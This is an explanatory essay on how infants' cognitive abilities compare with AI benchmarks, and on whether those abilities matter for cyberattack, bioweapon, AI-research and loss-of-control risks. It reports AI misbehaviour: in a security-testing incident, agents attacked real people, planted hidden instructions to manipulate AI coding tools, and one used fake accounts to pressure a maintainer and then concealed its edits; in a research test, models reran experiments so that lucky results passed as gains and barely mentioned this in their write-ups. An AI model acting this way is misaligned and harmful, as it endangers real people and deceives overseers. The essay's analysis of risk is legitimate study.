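Developers could have raised these scores by making models better at reasoning in general, or by training them on games like those in the test. ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's jump to stronger logical reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed the model after the format became public, so it may have trained the model for the skills and puzzle types involved. Official scores use games that are not public, so a model could not have reached them just by memorising the public ones, but practice on similar games could still help a great deal.

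One way to tell is to use a test that developers have not seen. On Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of interactive puzzles, Opus 5 scored 43.4, level with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. Its lead over the older Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common game mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a puzzle that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on data from the same genre.

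Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that a single unusual game proves little, since Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite scoring far lower overall. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, though by much less. Most likely, the gain was partly general and the headline number overstated it. Nobody has published a similar check for the later models that scored close to 100%.

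Results on successive versions of ARC support the same conclusion. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, although both rely on core knowledge concepts. The loss of memory between moves explains some of that drop. But if the model had solved the earlier puzzles through a general grasp of objects and causes, it would probably have scored higher on the ARC-AGI-3 games. ARC Prize does not treat a full score on ARC-AGI-3 as proof of general intelligence, because the games are closed worlds with fixed rules and goals.

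Ning expects interactive reasoning to follow the path of programming, where models first mastered small exercises, then competitions, and then much of the work programmers do. If so, training aimed at a test can be an early stage of acquiring the ability, and it would be a mistake to dismiss a gain just because developers trained for it.

Other gaps have closed more slowly. The best language model score on IntPhys 2 has risen from 56% to 77%, still well below people's, and no model beat chance on the 3-Cups task when it appeared in November. The date of such failures matters a great deal to anyone using them to judge risk. In January, the best AI got half of a children's picture test wrong, but by the summer that model was obsolete.

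### How many words a child hears

Language models learn from far more words than children do, a difference that scores don't show. Children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year, according to an estimate from the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text. Even at the top of that range, a 12-year-old has heard about 84 million. LeCun estimates that language models train on 20 to 30 trillion tokens. If a token is about three-quarters of a word, this is 15 to 22 trillion words, roughly 200,000 times as many as the child has heard.

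LeCun calculates that a four-year-old has taken in as many bytes through the eyes as a model takes in from text, so children seem to have no shortage of data. Both calculations are right about what they count, since a child gets few words but a great deal of other data. But sight cannot fully explain how children learn language from so few words, because children born blind also learn to talk.

The BabyLM competition limits entrants to 100 million words of training data, or 10 million in a smaller track. The organisers reported in 2023 that, on the competition's tests of grammar and language understanding, the first round's winning entries outperformed models trained on trillions of words. The winners did so partly by training on the same text many times, which a child cannot do with speech. In the second round, in 2024, entries that used more computing power tended to do better, which suggests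 that extra computation can make up for some missing data.

Two negative results from the competition are mild evidence against the proposal by Luo and colleagues that models should develop as children do instead of being scaled up. In the first round, many teams gave their models simple text before complex text, which mostly failed to help. In the second round, no entry in the track that combined text with images beat the organisers' own baseline. The evidence is only mild because simple text is not the same as core knowledge, and captioned pictures leave out much of what a child experiences.

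### Learning from an infant's point of view

Video models also get far more visual data than infants do. V-JEPA 2 trained on more than 1.7 million hours of video. An infant who is awake for ten hours a day has had about 1,500 hours of visual experience by five months, when infants already show surprise in the rotating-screen experiment. The model trained on over a thousand times as much, yet it still scores close to chance on IntPhys 2.

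Perhaps it helps infants that they see the same few objects again and again from close up. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, tested this by training a V-JEPA model on SAYCam, 472 hours of film from cameras that three young children wore on their heads for about two hours a week. They compared this model with three others on IntPhys 2.

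| Model | Training video | Score on IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 472 hours from children's head cameras | 50% |
| VideoMAE | Children's head cameras | 53% |
| V-JEPA | 128 hours of online tutorials | 54% |
| V-JEPA 2 | More than 1.7 million hours, mostly from the internet | 52% |

People score 96%. On the 506 pairs of the main test, guessing would usually score between about 46% and 54%, so none of the four models clearly did better than guessing. Su and colleagues concluded that changing the amount and kind of video may not be enough for current designs to learn intuitive physics.

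The experiment is less decisive than this suggests, because every model scored near chance and the scores therefore cannot show which training video was better. The first IntPhys would have been easier, but its flaw would have made the scores hard to trust. Su and colleagues also looked at how the models' surprise changed over time and found nearly the same pattern for possible and impossible films, so noise largely determined which film of a pair got the higher average.

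SAYCam's recordings also start when the children were six months old, after the age at which looking tests can first detect object permanence, continuity and solidity. Its 472 hours of video are about a third of what a five-month-old has seen. If infants learn these expectations from experience, they therefore do so from earlier and more plentiful material than the model received. Spelke's theory holds that some of the expectations are present from birth, in which case no amount of head-camera video would give a model the same starting point as an infant.

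Su and colleagues suggest that video alone may lack something that infants get from moving their own bodies, and propose adding data on motion and action. This explanation is plausible for expectations that appear late in the first year, but weaker for object permanence, which looking tests detect at three and a half months, before a baby can crawl or do much with its hands. Still, a baby that young moves its head and eyes and feels those movements, and a recording gives a model none of that information.

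Models trained on child-sized data have done better on tests closer to what they learned. *BabyVLM-V2* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapted the visual parts of the NIH Baby Toolbox, a set of assessments for young children, into ten tasks on spatial reasoning, memory and vocabulary. Its compact model, trained from scratch, did better than GPT-4o on some of them. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is well behind current models, but it had vastly more training than the compact model, and that did not guarantee even the skills of a small child.

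### Why efficiency matters more for forecasts

The amount of text a model was trained on is mostly irrelevant to judging the finished model, because training happens before anyone uses it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be just as valid if Claude had needed ten times as much text to help find it. A system that can carry out a cyberattack is equally dangerous whether it learned from a thousand examples or a billion.

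How much more experience an AI needs than a child helps predict which abilities will come next. An AI that needs 200,000 times as much can still get it in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. In running a business or handling fragile objects, each attempt takes time and may cost money, so the same inefficiency could hold progress back for years. LeCun's figure for training text already covers nearly everything public on the internet, so a skill that requires ten times more human writing cannot come from that source.

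AI's inefficient use of data also leaves room for sudden progress. Children learn language from under 100 million words, so learning from that little data is possible. If researchers found a method that came even partway to matching children's efficiency, developers could apply it to the data they already have, and slow areas such as robotics might speed up quickly. Anyone who expects slow progress because of the gap should therefore also give some weight to fast progress.

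The size of the gap depends on what counts as the child's training. Natural selection shaped the infant's brain over hundreds of millions of years, whereas a language model starts from random numbers, so perhaps the fair comparison is between a model's training and a childhood plus all the evolution before it. But the human genome has about three billion letters, which would fit in less than a gigabyte. It cannot hold anything like the contents of a trained language model, so evolution must pass on something compact, such as a good way of learning or a few core systems. Researchers could in principle find something equally compact for machines.

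If a system has to learn on the job, how efficiently it learns is part of its capability. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra with its memory kept used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This was surprising because ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people to master an unfamiliar game, even after it could win. A model that took an enormous amount of data to train can therefore learn a new game from less experience than a person needs. But these are short games with fixed rules, and it is much less clear how well the same model would learn a job that takes a person months to pick up.

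## Which infant abilities the main AI dangers would require

How quickly AI gains the infant abilities it still lacks matters for risk only if some dangerous task requires them. Finding out means examining what each of the main dangers would require of an AI system.

Even if a task requires an infant's abilities, the AI may not need to have them. A person can supply them by carrying out the model's written instructions, and engineers can often supply them with ordinary software and sensors. A missing infant ability limits a danger only where neither substitute would work.

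### What developers' safety frameworks measure

Leading AI developers publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Most contain capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that would pose a severe risk and require stronger safeguards.

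OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas, and METR (2026) was still judging OpenAI's models against it in June 2026. A model reaches the High level if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and the Critical level if it could open new ones. The table paraphrases some of the thresholds in OpenAI's framework and in the 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's frameworks.

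| Developer | Area | What the model could do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biology and chemistry (High) | Give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat |
| OpenAI | Cybersecurity (Critical) | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help |
| OpenAI | AI self-improvement (Critical) | Carry out AI research fully automatically |
| Google DeepMind | Manipulation | Substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings |
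| Google DeepMind | Instrumental reasoning | Understand its own situation and evade basic oversight |
| Anthropic | AI research | Do all the work of an entry-level researcher who works only remotely |

Two of the companies revised their frameworks in 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, added "tracked capability levels" in some areas to its existing critical levels. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers this an improvement but notes that the company still relies mostly on its own judgment. Anthropic made larger changes. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally promised to pause if it reached a capability level without adequate safeguards, and it substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is organised around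 risk reports, a safety roadmap and recommendations for the industry.

Each threshold in the table describes a harmful result or a job, and none measures AI against infants. The job in Anthropic's threshold is that of a researcher who can work remotely. A model could reach most of the thresholds without processing video.

The thresholds for manipulation and evading oversight come closest to an infant ability, because both can involve working out what people want and believe. Google DeepMind (2025) counts manipulation among its critical capabilities, while OpenAI deals with persuasion outside its framework, through rules on how people may use its products.

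### Cyberattack

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers. But because of the findings, they brought forward their own move to those standards from several years away to the first half of 2027.

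Cryptography of this kind relies on mathematical problems that would take far too long to solve without a secret key. A weakness is a quicker way to solve one of them. Looking for one means working with equations and programs, and doesn't require seeing objects or following them behind a screen. The same was true of two results in Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026). Researchers using Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a new attack on a cut-down version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use.

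Nobody has published infant-test scores for the unreleased models in the December findings, so those findings do not show that a model can do this work without an infant's grasp of objects. OpenAI's Astra is a better case. In September, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI said that Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would at first get its strongest abilities in that area. On IntPhys 2, GPT-6 Astra scored 77%, compared with 96% for people. Anyone waiting for AI to match people on that test before worrying about cyberattacks would still have been waiting. But Astra scored well above chance, so the case shows only that a model can be dangerous before it reaches the human level, not that it can be dangerous with no physical understanding.

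Hacking does require something like object permanence. A program may store a value and not use it until a thousand lines later, and an attacker has to remember that the value is still there. But a model can print the value, reread the file or keep notes, as GPT-6 Astra did when it played the ARC-AGI-3 games. V-JEPA 2's failure to predict a hidden ball after a third of a second is therefore very weak evidence about whether a model can track symbols that it can look up again.

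An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, shows how much an agent can attempt with text and code alone. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, on 28 July 2026 its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. The institute had been giving agents a cybersecurity challenge, and in 10 of the 122 runs, agents had gone beyond the test and targeted real people and organisations on the internet.

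Stokel-Walker adds in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that the runs covered seven models and that AISI counted 19 such actions. Seventeen occurred in runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other two in a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents sent malicious files to real people, planted hidden instructions meant to manipulate AI coding systems, and left behind accounts that later agents could reuse, all of which a person could have done from a keyboard.

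AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' safety filters, so the agents had not escaped from anything. Some of the prompts were also misconfigured. AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed. The incident is therefore good evidence of what agents will try when they have the means, but weaker evidence of how often they would succeed against a prepared target.

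Physical understanding could matter more in an attack meant to damage machinery, since the attacker would have to predict how the machinery would behave. Even then, the attacker would need knowledge of valves and safety systems, which engineers get from manuals and training long after infancy. Poor vision can also hinder an agent, as it did when the Gemini model clicked in the wrong place and reported that the publish button was broken. But an agent can often type commands instead of clicking buttons.

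### Biological weapons

In the biological case that worries developers most, the AI gives advice and a person does the laboratory work. The person already has the infant abilities the work requires, such as knowing that a flask is still there after the incubator door closes, so the AI would not need them. A lack of these abilities seems more likely to limit harm if the AI has to do the physical work itself.

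In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied how much such advice helps. In the summer of 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either language models or the internet alone. The novices attempted five laboratory tasks that together stood in for demanding virus research. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone. This difference could easily be due to chance.

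The models may still have helped a little. People who used them did better on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62 (a large help). So few people finished in either group that the trial could have missed an important effect. The models are also more than a year old, and newer ones may well be better at coaching.

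The novices failed even though models of that period did very well on written questions about laboratory problems, so knowing the answer was evidently not enough to get a result at the bench. In Götting and colleagues' *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the test.

Difficulty with handwork is an obvious possible explanation, because some laboratory skill is hard to put into words, such as noticing that a sample looks slightly wrong. But the novices may also have asked the wrong questions or ignored good answers, and the trial cannot separate these explanations. Adding a third group, coached by a model that received live camera footage of their work, would help separate them. If physical understanding were the main obstacle, this group should improve more than novices whose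 model received only their descriptions.

Even if handwork does limit harm, the novices lacked practice, not infant abilities. All of them had object permanence, and more than nine in ten still failed. An AI cannot give them practice by understanding hidden objects. An experienced biologist already has that practice and may be held back more by missing knowledge, which a model can supply through text.

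The infant tests would become relevant to biological risk if robots did the work in an ordinary, cluttered laboratory. Such a robot would need to keep track of containers it couldn't see and predict what would spill or fall. A machine that moves liquids between trays at fixed positions needs little understanding of objects, because engineers have programmed the positions in advance.

In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company had released three months earlier, answered only 32% of Li and colleagues' questions on object permanence correctly.

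### Automated AI research

Developers worry about automated AI research because a system that could improve its successors might speed up progress in every other dangerous ability. This research is done almost entirely in text and code, so a system should not need to understand physical objects to do it. But AI is much worse at parts of this research than at finding flaws in software.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new method for the later stages of training a model. Each had 3,000 hours of specialised chip time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent method devised by people, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither AI had seen the paper describing that method.

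On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement, but it made training much slower. When the researchers compared results after similar running times and counted only legitimate gains, the figure fell to 15%, and even that seemed to come from copying earlier methods Sol had access to. Epoch AI put Fable 5's result at 2%, which amounts to no useful improvement.

Several things held the models back:

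- **Ideas.** Neither produced a useful innovation of its own.
- **Execution.** Newer models that had probably met the paper in training still failed to match it. GPT-6 Astra did best, with a partial copy of the human method. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but gave up after several negative experiments.
- **Honest measurement.** When progress stalled, Sol and Fable 5 reran nearly identical training runs, so that a lucky result could pass for an improvement. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and its write-up barely mentioned them.

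The AI company Prime Intellect got a similar result in its own experiment, in which no run produced a fundamentally new method. It found that models differed widely in which experiments they chose, how carefully they carried them out and how they interpreted noisy results.

One of these weaknesses is in investigating surprises, which infants seem to do. In *Observing the Unexpected Enhances Infants' Learning and Exploration*, Stahl and Feigenson (2015) showed 11-month-olds a toy car that seemed to pass through a wall or float in the air. Infants who had seen it pass through the wall tended to bang it, and those who had seen it float tended to drop it, as though testing what had surprised them. When a method that worked for other researchers failed for Fable 5.1, it dropped the method instead of looking for a mistake in its implementation.

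There is little reason to conclude that an AI must learn to play with objects as infants do before it can assist AI researchers. When its memory was kept, GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 games, yet it could not fully match a published method it seemed to remember, so it lacked something besides skill at exploring small worlds. Training experiments are slow and noisy, whereas a move in a game has an immediate and clear effect.

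Public records of discoveries also suggest that infant abilities do not explain the pattern. METR (2026) reported in August that people and AI together were discovering software vulnerabilities and mathematical results faster than before. It found no clear acceleration across seven long-running efforts to make algorithms more efficient, even though AI had contributed to two of them. None of this work involves watching objects, so a lack of intuitive physics cannot explain why only some of it has clearly sped up.

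AI can speed up research without automating all of it. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The people could supply judgment where the model's was poor. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. In June, METR did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research, but the reasons to expect this to change have little to do with infant tests.

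### Loss of control

To avoid correction, an AI system might have to deceive its overseers by causing them to believe something false. Infants' social abilities seem most relevant here. Infants recognize other people's simple goals in their first year, and by about age four, most children understand that someone can hold a false belief.

Causing a false belief doesn't always require understanding false beliefs. A bird can mistake the markings on a moth's wings for eyes, though the moth has no idea what the bird thinks. A fraudulent email sent to a million people can work in the same way, because it needs to fool only a few of them. Deceiving one suspicious person over time is harder, because the deceiver has to keep track of what that person has seen, what they now suspect and what might change their mind.

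The worst case in the AISI incident was of this sort. An agent running on Mythos 5 looked up the maintainers of a real software project, submitted malicious code to it and used fake accounts to press one of them to accept the code. Such pressure works only if the maintainer thinks the accounts belong to different people. When the maintainer objected, the agent wrote "I don't think your warning is fair" (Constantin 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*). It also edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered coming back under another name.

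The agent behaved as if it were managing another person's beliefs, but it may have been reproducing a pattern common in written accounts of hacking, where intruders cover their tracks. Researchers could distinguish these explanations in a closed simulation by changing what the maintainer had already read. If the maintainer has just quoted a message back to the agent, an agent that tracks beliefs should not bother to hide that message, while one that follows a script might hide it anyway. The difference matters to the person being deceived only if it affects how well the deception works, and in this case the maintainer rejected the code.

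A failure to recognise people as people does not seem to explain the attack either. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the scenario in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less often. Mythos 5 could correctly describe its targets, but this did not reliably stop it from attacking them, so an infant test of whether it could tell agents from objects would have missed the problem.

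Specialists disagree about how to interpret the incident. Melanie Mitchell told Stokel-Walker, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks", and was more worried about people who deliberately give capable agents harmful tools. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which studies scheming by AI, pointed out that agents from several developers had repeatedly taken unauthorised routes when these looked useful. Both could be right, since the permissive conditions explain how the agents got the opportunity, while Hobbhahn is concerned that they took it.

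Poor scores on cartoon tests of goal-reading offer little protection, because an AI can deceive people by text without interpreting moving shapes. In June, METR judged that limited capability was still a more important safeguard against catastrophic loss of control than good behaviour, but this doesn't establish which capability is the limiting one. An AI that avoided being switched off for a while might need only computers and people it could mislead or pay. To last without people altogether, it would need machines to mine materials, repair power lines and make chips, and those machines would need nearly all the abilities the infant tests cover, as well as many others.

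### Cars and robots

A car has to allow for a cyclist who has gone behind a van, so driving plainly requires something like object permanence. It does not follow that a car must acquire this ability as an infant does. Tracking software can keep a list of nearby objects, each with a position and a speed. When one of them goes out of view, the program can estimate where it has gone:

estimated position = last position seen + speed × time out of view

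The estimate becomes less certain the longer the object is hidden, and eventually the program drops the object from the list. A programmer can write this rule in a few lines, though it is difficult to decide when the rule should apply. V-JEPA 2 had to learn from video whatever it represents about hidden balls.

A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 shows how that can go wrong. One of Uber's test cars hit a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software repeatedly switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time it stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she was going. The ten-month-olds who watched the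 duck and the shoe relied on position and movement rather than on kind, which would have worked better for the car.

In San Francisco in October 2023, a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. When Cruise issued a recall, it blamed the software that decides how to respond after a collision. A human driver who had just seen someone disappear under the front of the car would have assumed she was still there.

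These accidents are several years old, and the best record today is much better. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The cars could hardly have achieved this if they regularly lost track of pedestrians behind parked vans. So a company can build a specialised system that tracks hidden objects well enough for ordinary streets, even though general models still make mistakes about films of balls and screens.

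On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a stretch closed for construction. One tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and it paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. Its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. By the end of the month, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

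The car that tried to pass the patrol cars apparently treated them only as physical obstacles, and nothing in the account of the closure suggests that the cars lost track of a hidden object. A person would have understood that the officers were there to stop everyone. Inferring that purpose is closer to what infants do when they work out what a hand is reaching for than to tracking hidden objects, though it also takes knowledge of police and road closures that no infant has. A test with balls and screens would not have predicted the failure, and a test of inferring goals would have predicted it only if it included situations much like this one.

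Infant abilities therefore matter most directly in physical systems, but the harm these systems cause usually differs in kind from the harm that developers' frameworks address. A self-driving taxi that drives unsafely injures people near it, and a regulator can take it off the road. The physical abilities would matter for catastrophic risk if robots became cheap, numerous and able to work in places nobody had prepared for them.

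### The dangers compared

A link in the table is strong if an AI could do much less harm without the ability, and neither a person nor simple engineering could easily make up for its absence.

| Danger | Infant ability the AI would need | Strength of the link | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | None involving physical objects; it must keep track of unseen values in code | Very weak | Astra reached OpenAI's Critical threshold while scoring 77% on IntPhys 2 |
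| Biological weapons, with AI advising a person | Perhaps the ability to see what is going wrong at the bench | Weak, because the person supplies the physical abilities | Novices with all the infant abilities mostly failed, with or without AI |
| Biological weapons, with robots doing the work | Object permanence, solidity, support | Weak with fixed equipment, strong in an ordinary laboratory | The demands of the task; no trial yet |
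| Automated AI research | None involving physical objects; perhaps investigating surprises | Very weak for physics, uncertain for exploration | Models reached 15% and 2% of a human method's gain, held back by ideas, execution and misleading measurement |
| Deceiving overseers | Reading goals, and later in childhood beliefs | Fairly strong for the ability, weak for cartoon tests of it | Mythos 5's fake accounts and altered records |
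| AI that lasts without people | Nearly all the physical ones | Strong | The demands of the task; no existing system comes close |
| Accidents with cars and robots | Object permanence, continuity, solidity, goal-reading | Strong, though engineers can build in much of the tracking | The 2018 and 2023 accidents; Waymo's low crash rate and its failures at a road closure |

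## Whether uneven abilities make AI safer or more dangerous

GPT-6 Astra reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity while it was still well behind people at judging films of hidden objects. Some people find such uneven systems reassuring because their weak spots mean they still need human help. Others think the weak spots make the strengths more dangerous. A measure of how uneven a system is makes both arguments easier to assess, and researchers at Google DeepMind proposed one in January 2026.

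### Putting a number on jaggedness

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, treat jaggedness as a comparison with people. Everyone is better at some things than others, so a model with the usual human pattern of strengths and weaknesses counts as smooth. Their calculation has three steps:

1. For each task, work out how far the model is from the human average, in human standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another, and the result is called a z-score.
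2. Cut off z-scores above 3 or below −3, so that one extreme result does not swamp the others.
3. Take the standard deviation of the z-scores, which measures how spread out they are. This is the jaggedness index, *J*.

*z* = (model's score − human average) ÷ human standard deviation

*J* = √(average of (*z* − mean *z*)²)

Their example uses two tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 out of 15 on AIME, an American school mathematics contest in which people averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. Its *z* is (13.2 − 6.24) ÷ 3.5 = 1.99. On the first version of Chollet's ARC puzzles, a test of visual reasoning, it scored 41%. People averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, so Gemini's *z* is −1.02. With only two tasks, *J* is half the distance between the two *z* values, or about 1.50.

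Gemini 3 Pro, the next model, had z-scores of 2.29 and 0.47, so its *J* was 0.91. The average z-score rose from 0.49 to 1.38. Gemini had become both better and more even on these two tasks.

The index does not measure how capable a system is. A system would have a *J* of zero whether it was three standard deviations below people at everything or three above.

### How the choice of tasks changes the answer

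To show how the index behaves, suppose someone adds an infant physics test to the list and both models get the lowest possible z-score on it, −3.

| Tasks included | *J*, Gemini 2.5 Pro | *J*, Gemini 3 Pro | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and visual reasoning | 1.50 | 0.91 | Smoother |
| The same two and an infant physics test at −3 | 2.05 | 2.19 | More jagged |

The older model's index rises by more than a third, although its ability to write malicious code or advise on a virus has not changed. The trend between the models also reverses, and the newer model now looks more jagged because it improved at the other two tasks but stayed at the bottom on the infant test.

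Infant tests are especially likely to have this effect because nearly all adults pass them, so adult scores vary very little. If adults averaged 96% on such a test with a standard deviation of 4 points, a model that scored 77% would have a *z* of −4.75, which the cut-off would raise to −3. A model that guessed would also get −3, so the index would not show any progress until a model scored above 84%.

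Tests can also be too easy to measure the strongest abilities. A perfect score on AIME gives a *z* of only 2.50, so a model that could prove new theorems would score no higher than one that had just mastered the contest. The index also depends on which humans the model is compared with. The mathematics baseline comes from people who take the contest, who are far better at mathematics than most adults. Compared with ordinary adults, Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably reach the maximum of 3 in mathematics, which would raise its index for the original two tasks from 1.50 to 2.01.

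Morris and colleagues present their numbers as an illustration and do not endorse these benchmarks. They suggest that researchers could choose tasks from a list of human mental abilities, a list of practical skills, or records of what people use AI for. Infant tests would belong on the first list. Morris and colleagues warn that using this list could lead people to overlook skills that humans lack, and may not predict how well a model does practical work.

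### Weak spots as a brake

One argument that unevenness protects people is that a very jagged system may be a specialist. Morris and colleagues suggest that such a system would need people to bridge the gaps in its abilities, so it would arguably pose less risk of escaping control than a smooth one. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, similarly writes in *The Shape of AI* (2025) that even a very smart AI cannot automate a whole job if it fails at one critical part.

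A system can also do a task well on one attempt and badly on the next. This matters for long plans, where a single lapse can undo everything before it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models tried 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark, such as finding information on the web, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. Each model tried each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail, changed data formats and asked the models how confident they were.

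They measured consistency on a task as:

consistency = (2 × success rate − 1)²

An agent that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36, while one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. It makes sense to score constant failure this high because a person can plan around it more easily than around an agent that fails one time in five.

Across models released over 24 months, overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and hardly any on the assistant tasks. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they had more ways to attempt a task. Most models still performed well when tools failed, but many did much worse when an instruction was reworded. Newer models estimated their overall success rate more accurately, but on the assistant tasks they were not noticeably better at identifying which of their answers were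 wrong.

Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, uses these results to argue that an AI takeover is unlikely for now. Any route to one would require AI systems reliable enough to complete it. An AI that ran a secret criminal enterprise, for instance, would have to avoid getting caught for months or years. Skorburg illustrates the difficulty with a model that succeeds at a task 80% of the time:

- It succeeds at least once in four attempts 99.8% of the time (1 − 0.2⁴).
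- It succeeds in all four attempts only 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

He also cites a test of real tax work. The best models succeeded on 78% of single attempts, but got all five attempts right in only 29% of cases. This is what one would expect if the attempts were independent, since 0.78⁵ is about 0.29. The models therefore seem to have made scattered mistakes instead of getting the same cases wrong each time.

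Businesses already limit their agents for this reason. Skorburg cites a study of more than a hundred people who build AI agents. It found that 68% of the deployed agents it could measure took at most ten steps before a person intervened.

### When an agent can try again

The same arithmetic can support the opposite conclusion. An agent with an 80% chance of completing each step of a 20-step plan will complete the whole plan about 1% of the time (0.8²⁰) if it gets one try at each step. If it can tell when a step has failed and can try each step up to four times, it will complete the plan about 97% of the time (0.9984²⁰). The agent is no more skilled in the second case, but a single failed attempt no longer ends the plan.

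An attacker trying to exploit a software flaw can often keep trying until one attempt works. But an AI trying to deceive an alert overseer for a year may be exposed by a single mistake. Unreliability should therefore be better protection against a long deception than against a cyberattack.

Agents have also completed some long projects in which software could reveal many of their mistakes. *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章*, an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), describes how an engineer at Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5.2 an empty folder and asked for a prototype operating system. The model directed more than 1,000 other agents for eight days, and the result ran on a laptop. Another team of 1,000 agents translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. They took 30 hours with almost no human help, whereas an earlier effort with a human guide had taken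 11 days.

The latest models Rabanser and colleagues tested included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and these projects used newer ones. The projects are also success stories, so they do not show how often similar projects fail. The research by Rabanser and colleagues covers only two benchmarks, with one software setup for each, and does not test how agents behave when someone attacks them. Two of the researchers, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, had earlier argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that people should think of AI as a technology like electricity or the internet rather than as a potential superintelligence.

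Agents do not need to be highly reliable to cause serious trouble. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes groups of OpenAI's agents that coordinated during the summer of 2026 to cheat on tasks and obtain resources and internet access. Yudkowsky and Soares are known for arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, and their account is dramatic. But the hack of Hugging Face that summer did happen, and it did not require an error-free system.

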